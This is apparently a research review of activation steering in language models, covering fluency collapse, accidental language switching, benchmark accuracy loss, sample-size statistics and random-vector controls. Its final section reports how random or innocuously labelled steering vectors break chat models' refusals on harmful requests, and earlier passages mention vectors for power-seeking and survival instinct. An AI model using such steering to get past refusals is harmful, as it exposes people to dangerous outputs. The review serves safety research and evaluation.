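Adding a steering vector at every layer can affect fluency in some models far more than in others. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) steered all 32 layers at full strength. It reports that perplexity rose by about 4,600 in Llama 3 8B but hardly changed in the multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B. Dividing the vector added at each layer by the square root of 32 made the effect on Llama's target behavior mildly positive. The paper's hypothesis is that collapse depends more on some property of the model and the behavior than on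 which layers are steered.

### Answers in another language

Steering Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE feature for Portugal makes it start answering in Portuguese, even if the goal was only to make it talk about the country. The two concepts probably overlap because texts about Portugal and texts in Portuguese have a lot in common.

Most measurements of language switching come from researchers who caused it on purpose. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) used SAE features for particular languages and found that the answers kept their meaning. Success varied by layer and by language. In some of the best layers of Gemma 2 9B, such as 23 and 29, individual attention heads amplified the language direction. In layer 30, the effect was just as strong but spread more widely.

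*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) made steering vectors by subtracting activations for one language from those for another, such as English from Dutch. It counted steering as successful only if the sentence contained the intended word and did not stutter. Even with a weight chosen on separate examples, steering worked at only 20% to 40% of layers on average, though vectors toward English were less sensitive to the layer. So a language vector can also make the model repeat itself instead of switching languages cleanly.

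The strength needed also differs between models. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) settled on a coefficient of 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, both meant to be conservative. Much of that gap may come from the size of the activations, since Aparin and Gaintseva also had to search a much wider range of coefficients in Gemma. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding a language vector to every token makes the model worse at predicting other languages, just as the French feature made Dutch text hard to predict.

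None of this shows how often a vector meant to steer something else accidentally changes the language. Repetition counts would not detect the change, and a judge that scores only fluency could give full marks to an answer in good Portuguese. Running a language-identification program on the answers would detect it with very little compute.

### How the damage builds up

Steering usually adds the vector again at every token the model generates. Because of how attention works, when the model processes token 200, the layers above the steered one also use what they computed for earlier tokens, which the vector had already altered.

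Experiments confirm that the number of steered tokens matters. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decided at random for each token whether to add an SAE-based vector. In Gemma 2 2B, steered away from toxicity, both perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, with one method of choosing which tokens to steer:

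| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-word runs | Comparisons won against unsteered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.2 | 27.2 | 0.03 | 39.6% |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 0.06 | 38.2% |
| 0.8 | 44.1 | 0.11 | 37.4% |
| 1 | 48.6 | 0.12 | 38.4% |

The last column, judged by GPT-5 mini, behaves differently from the others. Steering a fifth of the tokens avoids most of the repetition, but the judge likes the answers no better than those with every token steered. Loops seem to need dense steering, while a few steered tokens are enough to make an answer less useful. (Steering fewer tokens also means less steering in total, so the table can't show whether repeated addition is worse than the same amount of steering concentrated in a few places.)

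What the vector does to an individual activation depends on both angle and norm. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two by building the steered activation to order:

h′ = β‖h‖ × (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and u is the direction of the part of the original activation perpendicular to v. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and v, so it sets how closely the activation points toward the concept. The number β is the ratio of the new norm to the old one. For comparison, an activation that starts perpendicular to v and reaches γ = 0.7 by plain addition becomes 1.4 times as long.

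They tested seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, always steering at three quarters of the model's depth. The table gives the steered models' average perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered value.

| γ | Norm unchanged (β = 1) | Norm raised by a fifth (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
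| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Changing the angle causes most of the harm, and the harm grows faster as the angle increases. The norm matters only once the angle is large, but then it matters a good deal. At γ = 0.7, cutting the norm by a tenth raised the multiple to 262.5. Scores for the target behavior changed by no more than 2.5 points across all the norms tested. With the norm unchanged, the average gain in the target behavior fell from 6.7 points to 3.5 when the angle increased from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.7.

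Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that the norm acts as a kind of capacity, so if it is fixed and the concept takes up more of it, less is left for grammar, context and everything else the model needs. At γ = 0.7 with the norm raised by a fifth, the part of the activation at right angles to v keeps 86% of the original activation's length, and perplexity is multiplied by 83.5. At γ = 0.5 with the norm unchanged, that part keeps 87%, but perplexity is multiplied by only 7.98. Crowding out therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the component along v must also do damage in some other way.

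The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the average at large angles, with a multiple of 19.2 at γ = 0.5 and 453 at γ = 0.7. This adds to the doubt about whether larger models stay fluent under stronger steering, but it is only one large model, and predicting Wikipedia text is a different task from writing an answer.

A fixed coefficient also rotates some tokens' activations more than others, because activations differ in norm and in how far they already point along v. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that kept the norm unchanged and reached the same average γ, but distributed the rotation differently across tokens. At high strength, the two methods' perplexities diverged widely. Some tokens can therefore be steered much too far even when the average strength looks safe. Loops could plausibly start at those tokens, though nobody has shown this.

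The effects described so far can occur without the model reading its own output, since perplexity also rose sharply on Wikipedia passages written by people. In open-ended writing, a feedback effect probably adds to them. Once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", it activates that concept itself at the next token, so the steering vector is added to an activation that already points in its direction. Louapre suggests this as a reason why plain addition may overshoot.

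An illustrative calculation with Louapre's numbers shows how large the effect could be. Adding 8.5 along v to an activation of norm 15 at right angles to v gives γ = 0.49. If the text so far has already raised the activation along v to 4.77, the highest value recorded for the feature, and the norm is still 15, the same addition gives γ = 0.68. In the Wikipedia test, that is roughly the difference between an eightfold and a hundredfold rise in perplexity, although plain addition also lengthens the activation and so does less harm than the norm-preserving version. Direct evidence would require recording γ at each token of an answer that collapses.

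The last step, from a distorted activation to a loop, is the least understood. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) found SAE features that induce repetition when amplified, mainly in the middle and final layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One conjecture is that steering in the middle layers activates such features by accident, which would explain why vectors for unrelated concepts cause similar loops.

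Some evidence suggests that loops depend on the vector still being applied. In *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect. If a model's own steered text were enough to keep it looping, removing the vector partway through should help little. But the vector may have been removed before any loop began. A better test would be to remove it from a model that is already looping and check whether the text recovers.

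Occasionally the model retracts a steered statement while the vector is still being applied, as in Louapre's example "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." One possible explanation is that other features suppress a concept once it becomes too active. Looking at the activations just before "No" might show whether such features exist.

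## Testing knowledge and reasoning under steering

A steered model can write readable text and still answer fewer factual questions correctly, or make more mistakes in calculations, than it did without steering. Published measurements of this loss vary widely. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found that steering lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by about 20 percentage points. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, steered a model of similar size and saw no change larger than half a point. Steering strength explains much of the difference, but the type of question and the way researchers score the answers also matter.

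### Choosing questions and scoring answers

MMLU questions have four options, and there are two common ways to score the answers. The quicker way is to check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability right after the question. This takes a single pass through the model and always produces an answer. The other way is to have the model write out its reasoning and state its answer in a fixed format, then use a program to extract the letter.

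Steering has more chances to cause errors when a model writes out its reasoning, because the vector usually acts on every token and each step builds on earlier ones. If steering lowers the chance of getting a single step right from 99% to 95%, accuracy drops by 4 points on a one-step question, but the chance of getting every step right in an eight-step problem falls from 92% to 66%. A test with only one-step questions could therefore miss most of the damage, so it makes sense to add problems that need written steps, such as the school math problems in GSM8K.

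A steered model sometimes gives no valid answer at all. Sprejer and colleagues counted these cases as wrong, which suits anyone who has to use the model, but it mixes two kinds of failure:

overall accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

If missing answers count as wrong, a model that answers 70% of the questions and gets 66% of those right has an accuracy of 46%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% when prompted and 46% when steered, so in principle missing answers alone could explain its whole loss. Excluding missing answers from the score would be worse, because the questions a damaged model still answers may be the easy ones. The best solution is to count missing answers as wrong and report how many there were.

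A model that guesses every answer on a four-option test scores about 25%, so a score far below that usually means that answers are missing, not just that the model has lost knowledge. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports that strong steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy to 1.7%. It also reports that another steered model, Phi-3 Mini, chose C far more often than any other letter. Counting how often a model picks each letter requires no extra runs and can show whether it has stopped responding to the question.

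Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 45.9% on MMLU in Cao and colleagues' test and 59.6% in Li and colleagues' safety audit. That gap is larger than most of the steering effects in either study. It probably comes from differences in prompts and scoring, so a steered score is of little use unless it is compared with an unsteered score from the same code.

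### How many questions are enough

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Sprejer and colleagues used 171 questions, three from each subject. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 171) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. A different random set of 171 questions could have given 58% or 72%.

The table shows the standard error at 65% accuracy for some test sizes. The last column gives two standard errors of the difference between two runs, assuming each run used its own random questions.

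| Questions | Standard error (points) | Difference equal to two standard errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 | 16.9 |
| 171 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| 285 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 570 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,710 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 14,042 (the full MMLU test set) | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Using the same questions with and without the vector makes the test more sensitive, because only questions whose result changes affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 171 questions, steering turns 12 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 8/171, or 4.7 points. The standard error of that change is √(12 + 4 − (12 − 4)²/171) / 171, or 2.3 points, so the drop is about two standard errors. Treating the runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 5.2 points, too large to distinguish the drop from noise.

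Repeating the questions with more vectors improves precision less than it seems to. With 14 behaviors, Sprejer and colleagues had 2,394 answers for each method. If these were independent, the standard error would be only 1.0 point. But a model that can't do a certain algebra problem will probably get it wrong under most of the 14 vectors, so the repeats add little new information. If the results for the same question have an average correlation of r, the effective number of answers is 2,394 / (1 + 13r). At r = 0.5 that is 319, for a standard error of 2.7 points. At r = 1 it is 171, the number of questions. A simple remedy is to average the 14 results for each question and calculate the standard error from the 171 averages.

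A 20-point loss is far too large to be sampling error under any of these assumptions. But the correction matters for smaller differences, including most of the small losses other researchers have reported.

### Large losses

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behavior, such as being funny. The tool generates example texts with and without the behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers tested 14 behaviors, including being concise, motivational, diplomatic and misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote out their reasoning for each MMLU question, and GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of that reasoning from 1 to 5.

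| Method | 8B accuracy | 8B coherence | 70B accuracy | 70B coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Prompt asking for the behavior | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

The averages combine very different results for individual behaviors. The smaller model scored about 61% when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but a test of 171 questions is too small to reliably distinguish that from its unsteered score. It scored 33% when steered to be emotional, 32% when humorous and 25% when educational. The larger model's accuracy fell to 36% when it was steered to be motivational.

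Prompting for the same behaviors did not reduce accuracy, and Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the steering mechanism. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the prompts barely changed the behavior. On a 5-point scale for the target behavior, they raised the smaller model's average from 2.78 to 2.98 and the larger model's from 3.09 to 3.11. Combining the two methods gives better evidence. In the smaller model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer raised the behavior score from 3.34 to 3.86 and accuracy by almost 7 points, so a stronger target behavior doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

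Less coherent responses were also less accurate. Those rated 1 for coherence were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those rated 5. Sprejer and colleagues take this as a sign that steering disrupts reasoning as well as wording. But incoherent responses often lacked a valid final answer, so they automatically counted as wrong. Hard questions may also lead to both incoherent text and wrong answers, even without steering.

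O'Brien and colleagues found large losses from clamping just one SAE feature. To make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests, they looked for features that were active when it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the most effective one.

| Clamp value | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

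TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model was not refusing to answer test questions, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in every group of MMLU subjects, including mathematics. The SAE itself does not explain the drop either. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, without changing any feature, lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points and raised the GSM8K score by 3.2.

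Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy did at least as much damage as amplifying the refusal feature. With the philosophy feature amplified, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering toward refusal is therefore not unusually harmful to a model's knowledge.

### Small losses

Panickssery and colleagues found little change in MMLU performance under CAA, but they used only 570 questions, so they could have missed a loss of several points.

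Cao and colleagues used a different kind of vector, which they started at zero and trained on pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the target behavior more likely and the opposite answer less likely, while subtracting it does the reverse. They tested four such vectors on 1,710 MMLU questions. These targeted power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and willingness to be made less helpful, harmless and honest. The largest change in accuracy, from 45.9% to 45.4%, was about nine questions.

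However, they measured accuracy only at multipliers of −1 and 1, while their examples of steered text go up to 2. In one example, they asked the model whether it would want to be president of the United States. With the power-seeking vector at a multiplier of 1, it talked about the difficulties of the job, and it said yes only at 2. So the accuracy test may have covered settings at which the target behavior was still weak.

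The audit by Li and colleagues included a capability check of six models with three vectors, each at multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5. They report that the largest changes were typically below 5%. That is true of four models, but not of the other two:

| Model | MMLU without steering | MMLU with steering (range of six settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5% to 67.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% |
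| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1% to 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9% to 58.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0% to 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1% to 81.4% |

Llama 2 lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six settings, whether the vector was added or subtracted. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model seems to gain up to 12.3 points, but its unsteered score is well below that of the 3-billion-parameter version. This suggests a problem with the format of its answers, which steering may have changed without improving the model's knowledge. The larger Qwen models provide the most convincing evidence here that steering can leave knowledge mostly intact.

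Two 2026 studies of moral judgment varied the steering strength more systematically. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and measured steering strength as a fraction of the activation norm. At a strength of 0.2 in either direction, none of the 11 models lost more than 2.25 points on MMLU, and nine stayed within 1 point. At 0.4, several lost more than 4 points, so they chose 0.2 as their limit.

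Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made steering vectors from pairs of moral dilemmas that differ only in context, such as whether the hostages in a kidnapping are strangers or the reader's family. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and then restored each activation to its original norm, so that only its direction changed. MMLU accuracy was 68.8% without steering and between 65.7% and 67.8% at the strongest settings, which changed the model's moral choices.

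### Why the results differ

Steering strength is the best-supported explanation for capability loss. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of making steering vectors in the small model Gemma 2 2B. It scaled all the vectors to the same length, so a given coefficient changed the activations by the same amount for every method. At coefficients below 50, MMLU accuracy stayed near its unsteered level. It dropped steeply between 50 and 150 and approached zero above that. The curves were similar for all four methods, so accuracy depended more on steering strength than on the method used to find the vector.

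At low strengths, three of the methods also slightly improved scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Soo and colleagues suggest a little noise may help the model. They used only the first ten questions from each category, so chance is a simpler explanation.

The strengths in these studies can't all be compared directly, because a clamp value of 12 in Phi-3 Mini, a coefficient of 50 in Gemma and Auto Steer's default are in different units. The studies with large losses may simply have steered more strongly, but checking this would require measuring the size of each change relative to the activation. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, and they acknowledge that a lower one might have avoided much of the damage.

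The number of features probably matters mainly because it changes the total strength of the steering. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini at 12. Clamping each feature alone left MMLU accuracy at 57.5% and 36.0%, and clamping both lowered it to 26.0%, about the level of guessing. But with both features clamped at 4, MMLU accuracy was 65.8% and GSM8K accuracy was 84.5%, slightly better than without steering.

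Yu and colleagues kept the size of the push constant by combining ten SAE features into a single vector of fixed length. At a strength of 0.2, three of four models lost at most 1.3 points on MMLU. The fourth, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, lost about 3.4, more than with the mean-difference vectors, so the vector's direction also matters. The ten-feature vectors usually had a stronger effect on the moral answers too, which may explain some of the extra loss.

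The effect of the scoring method is harder to isolate. Yu and colleagues steered only the last token of each prompt and read the answer from the probabilities at that position, so the vector acted once. Sprejer and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning under steering, so the damage could build up. This fits the small losses in the first study and the large losses in the second, but the studies also differ in steering strength, vectors and models.

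O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the same feature at the same strengths on both MMLU and GSM8K, so their results for the two benchmarks can be compared more closely. The model only had to give an answer on MMLU, but it had to write out the steps on GSM8K.

| Clamp value | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 59.1% | 60.7% |
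| 3 | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 0.4% |

At steering values up to 2, MMLU declined more than GSM8K. Then, between 2.5 and 3, GSM8K fell by 54 points and MMLU by 6. One possible reason is that a model can correct small slips as it writes, until the text itself breaks down. If so, scores on tasks with written reasoning would change little under mild damage and then drop suddenly. Which benchmark falls more varies, though. In Phi-3 Mini, steering with one of the refusal features lowered MMLU by 11.3 points and GSM8K by only 5.6.

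Raj's model lost accuracy on GSM8K at settings that largely preserved its MMLU scores, which also suggests that steering damages math more, though the GSM8K result comes from only 64 questions. A researcher could separate the effect of scoring from that of subject matter by giving a model the same MMLU questions twice at the same steering strength, asking first for only a letter and then for written reasoning as well.

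Model size doesn't explain the gap. With Auto Steer, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 13.5 points compared with prompting, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 19.9. The larger model was therefore more robust in points lost, but less robust in relative terms, because its error rate doubled from 13% to 27%, while the smaller model's rose by about 60%, from 34% to 54%. Among the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, the smallest changed least, and Hao and colleagues found larger losses in a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

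Finally, the damage may depend on how closely the steered concept relates to the task. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, the behaviors that did the least harm, such as being concise or diplomatic, suit an exam answer, while humor and emotion don't. But Auto Steer chooses its feature values separately for each behavior, so unusual behaviors may also have been steered more strongly.

Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest nearly the opposite, that a vector most harms performance on questions close to its own subject. The table shows the effect of their vector for emotional context. The last two columns are parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments.

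| Coefficient | MMLU average | Science and math | Humanities | Everyday morality | Utilitarian judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 65.8% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 68.9% |
| 0 | 68.8% | 59.3% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| 5 | 66.9% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 72.0% | 61.2% |

At a coefficient of 5, science and math scores barely changed, while humanities scores, which include questions on moral disputes, fell 3.5 points. Scores on the moral tests changed the most, each in one direction of steering. Both patterns could be real, since a vector may interfere with related knowledge at moderate strengths and disrupt nearly everything at high ones, as the philosophy feature did in Phi-3 Mini.

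### What an unchanged MMLU score can hide

A score can stay the same under steering because it was already no better than chance. In Li and colleagues' test, Gemma 7B scored 22.0% with and without steering, which is below the level of guessing, so the result can't show whether steering damaged the model. In Sauter and Schirmer's test, the model scored 49.7% on the duties part of ETHICS and 50.1% on the justice part at every steering strength, which is chance level because the questions have two possible answers. Before using a benchmark to check for damage, researchers should confirm that the unsteered model scores clearly above chance on it.

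The vector may also have had hardly any effect during the test. In Li and colleagues' results, each of the four Qwen models has exactly the same accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, in all six steered settings as without steering. The models may really be robust to steering on this test, but that would be surprising because the same vectors changed their MMLU scores. The steering might also have been too weak to change any answers in that format, or might not have been active at all. Checking that the model's output probabilities change during the benchmark run would rule out inactive steering.

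Even a sound MMLU result covers only part of what a model can do. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a second refusal feature at 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6 points on MMLU, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 39% and its TruthfulQA accuracy dropped by 16 points. A short multiple-choice test alone would have made this setting look usable for work that involves calculation.

Steering can change a model's behavior while leaving its knowledge mostly intact. Li and colleagues ran their benchmarks to check that changes in safety did not simply reflect a less capable model. The "Self-Awareness" vector made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer far more harmful requests, but at a multiplier of 1.5 it lowered the model's MMLU accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.2%.

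## Using random directions as a control

When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a Western philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model lost at least as much accuracy as it did with a refusal feature. This suggests that the large change to the activations caused the loss, regardless of what the feature represented. A random-direction control tests this explanation by checking whether a random vector of the same size, which represents no particular concept, does the same harm.

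Comparing a steering vector with random vectors helps researchers decide whether to lower the steering strength or change the vector. A side effect that random vectors reproduce still counts as a side effect, because users get the same wrong answers either way.

### Running the control

The simplest control is a random Gaussian vector. The researcher draws one number per dimension from a normal distribution, then rescales the result to match the length of the added steering vector, αv. The layer, steered tokens, prompts, sampling settings and judge stay the same. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a Gaussian vector and any fixed direction averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the control vector is almost perpendicular to the direction of the concept being studied.

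The part of an effect that belongs to the direction is then a difference:

direction-specific effect = effect of v − average effect of random vectors of the same length

Subtracting the effect of a random direction can change the conclusion. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories toward or away from a category labeled SOCIAL. At the second-highest strength, a random direction lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with no steering, steering toward SOCIAL with the real vector raised the rate by 17.1 points and steering away lowered it by 24.4, so the vector seemed better at removing the category than at adding it. Compared with the random direction, the changes were +23.7 and −17.8, so it seemed better at adding the category. But the experiment used only one random direction, so the 6.6-point drop may be peculiar to that direction.

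A random vector has to be the same length as the steering vector it is compared with. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used random vectors of length 1 on one benchmark, which are easy to beat if the real vectors are longer. On a second benchmark, a set of math problems in 12 languages, it matched each random vector's length to the real one's. The real vectors scored 65.9 and the random ones 62.4, and the real ones did better in 10 languages.

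### Choosing the meaningless vector

Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A mean-difference steering vector is computed from activations, so it tends to lie along the directions where they vary most, while a Gaussian vector spreads its length evenly over all directions. Later layers may therefore respond less to the Gaussian vector, regardless of what either vector represents.

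Other controls remove this difference and several more:

| Control vector | How to make it | What it rules out if the real vector does more |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random numbers, rescaled | The size of the push |
| Covariance-matched | Differences between randomly paired activations, or random draws with the same covariance as the activations | A push along directions in which activations normally vary |
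| Shuffled labels | The usual recipe on the original examples, with the labels assigned at random | The choice of examples and the extraction method |
| Unrelated concept | An SAE feature or mean-difference vector for something else | Any push toward a recognizable concept |
| Reversed | −v | A push either way along the same line |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, match the covariance by pairing ordinary texts at random, subtracting one activation from the other in each pair, averaging 30 such differences and rescaling the result. This is how a mean-difference vector is made, except that the pairs have no concept in common. Some earlier experiments pushed an activation toward another randomly chosen activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that this direction includes the negative of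 the original activation, so the push partly erases the original. Using the difference between two other activations avoids this problem.

A control vector computed from shuffled labels needs to be rescaled to the length of the real vector. If a researcher splits the same examples into two random groups, the group averages are nearly equal, and the difference between them shrinks as the number of examples grows. Without rescaling, the control would shift the model's activations much less than the real vector does.

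*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. It used vectors meant to make a model carry out a particular word task. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four other vectors of equal length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, but three structured comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector scored only 0.18, so a researcher who had used it as the sole control would have concluded that the effect was specific to the right vector.

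The reversed vector, −v, differs from a random direction as a control because it should reduce the target behavior. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a vector for analogies raised a Gemma model's analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. A side effect that appears with both signs, like Llama 2's loss on MMLU in Li and colleagues' audit, is more likely to be general damage. This test isn't conclusive on its own, because moving either way along that particular line might be unusually harmful.

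*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* combines several controls into one pass-or-fail test. For example, a vector for Paris must make Paris more probable relative to Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo must do the opposite, and random vectors must do neither. The researchers chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, and between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed in five Qwen3 models. Choosing settings on separate data matters for any control, because the comparison favors the real vector if researchers tune the strength to make that vector look best and then run the random vectors at the same strength on the same prompts.

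Raj adds a control in which each control vector matches the real vector in how much it disturbs the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, rather than in length. The disturbance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far steering moves the model's output probabilities from their unsteered values. This control is a stricter test for spillover, because a random vector of equal length may disturb the model less overall. It is unsuitable for testing general damage such as fluency loss, because it makes the general disturbance equal by design.

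### Why one random vector is too few

Random directions vary widely in their effects. *GEMS* (2026) measured the share of 50 prompts on which steering raised the probability of a group of words. The share averaged 77% for its real vectors. For random vectors from three seeds (starting points for the random number generator), each tested in six conditions, it ranged from 10% to 76%. A researcher who tested only one random vector could have concluded that the real vectors did no better than random ones, or could have overstated their effect, depending on the vector drawn.

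In *GEMS*, four of the 18 results for random vectors were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. This is probably because one vector can shift the probabilities the same way on most prompts. Testing more prompts then gives a more precise estimate of that vector's effect, but no information about other random vectors.

A better method is to draw many random vectors and see where the real one ranks among them. If N random vectors were tested and k of them had an effect at least as large as the real vector's, the empirical p-value is

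p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

If the real vector were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top k + 1 would be exactly (k + 1)/(N + 1). The added ones also prevent a p-value of zero, which can't be justified with a finite number of random vectors.

Suppose a vector for cheerfulness makes a model answer 9 of 100 harmful requests, up from none without steering. The researcher runs the same requests with 99 random vectors of the same length. These make the model answer 4 requests on average, and three of them make it answer 9 or more. The p-value is then (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. So the cheerfulness vector probably does more harm than a typical random vector of the same length, but about 4 of its 9 harmful answers would be expected from a random vector.

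The number of random vectors limits how small p can be. The minimum is 0.5 with one vector, 0.09 with ten and 0.05 with 19. A researcher who checks ten side effects at a threshold of 0.05 has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent. A standard correction is to divide the threshold by ten, which lowers it to 0.005 and requires at least 199 random vectors. If a side effect can go either way, such as a change in political leaning, k should include changes of at least the same size in either direction.

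With a fixed amount of compute, testing many random vectors on a moderate number of prompts is often better than testing a few vectors on a large number. The average and range of the random results should accompany the p-value, because the p-value depends on N and doesn't give the size of the difference.

### *The Rogue Scalpel*

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They steered chat models with random vectors and measured how often the models answered harmful requests. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm. Without steering, every model refused all 100.

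They set the steering strength to between 0.25 and 2 times the average activation norm and steered both the prompt and the answer, except for special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Another model, Qwen3 8B, judged whether each answer was harmful. Its rubric counted incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so broken text could not inflate the count of harmful answers. People checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and agreed with it on 94.

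Korznikov and colleagues first tested one request, for a bomb-making tutorial, with 1,000 random vectors at each setting. Falcon 3 7B complied at most 3% of the time, at a strength of 0.75. At higher strengths its answers became incoherent, so they counted as safe. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate reached 18%, but only at a strength of 2. Steering had much less effect in late layers than in early and middle ones.

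For the main test they chose more moderate strengths: 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B. At these strengths the models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU, and Llama lost less than 1%. They ran all 100 requests with each of 1,000 random vectors in the middle layer. Llama answered 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception.

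The same test on Llama with 1,000 SAE features again gave a rate of 4.6%. The features that caused the most harmful answers had harmless labels such as "brand identity" and were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. The results with random vectors suggest that, on average, adding a vector of that size is enough to cause harmful answers. Without that control, someone who tested only the brand identity feature might look for a link between branding and crime.

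Features vary widely around this average. Of the 1,000 features, 183 broke none of the 100 refusals, 353 broke at least five, and the worst broke 35. If each feature had a 4.6% chance of breaking each refusal, independently, at most 9 would have broken none. Random vectors also vary widely, and 387 of them broke at least five refusals in Llama. The worst feature is the most extreme of 1,000, so to show that it was harmful because of its concept, a researcher would have to compare it with the worst of the 1,000 random vectors, not with the average one.

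Screening for dangerous vectors is difficult because a vector that stops the model from refusing one category of harmful request often doesn't work on another. A vector could pass a check on ten fraud requests and still make the model answer a request for malware.

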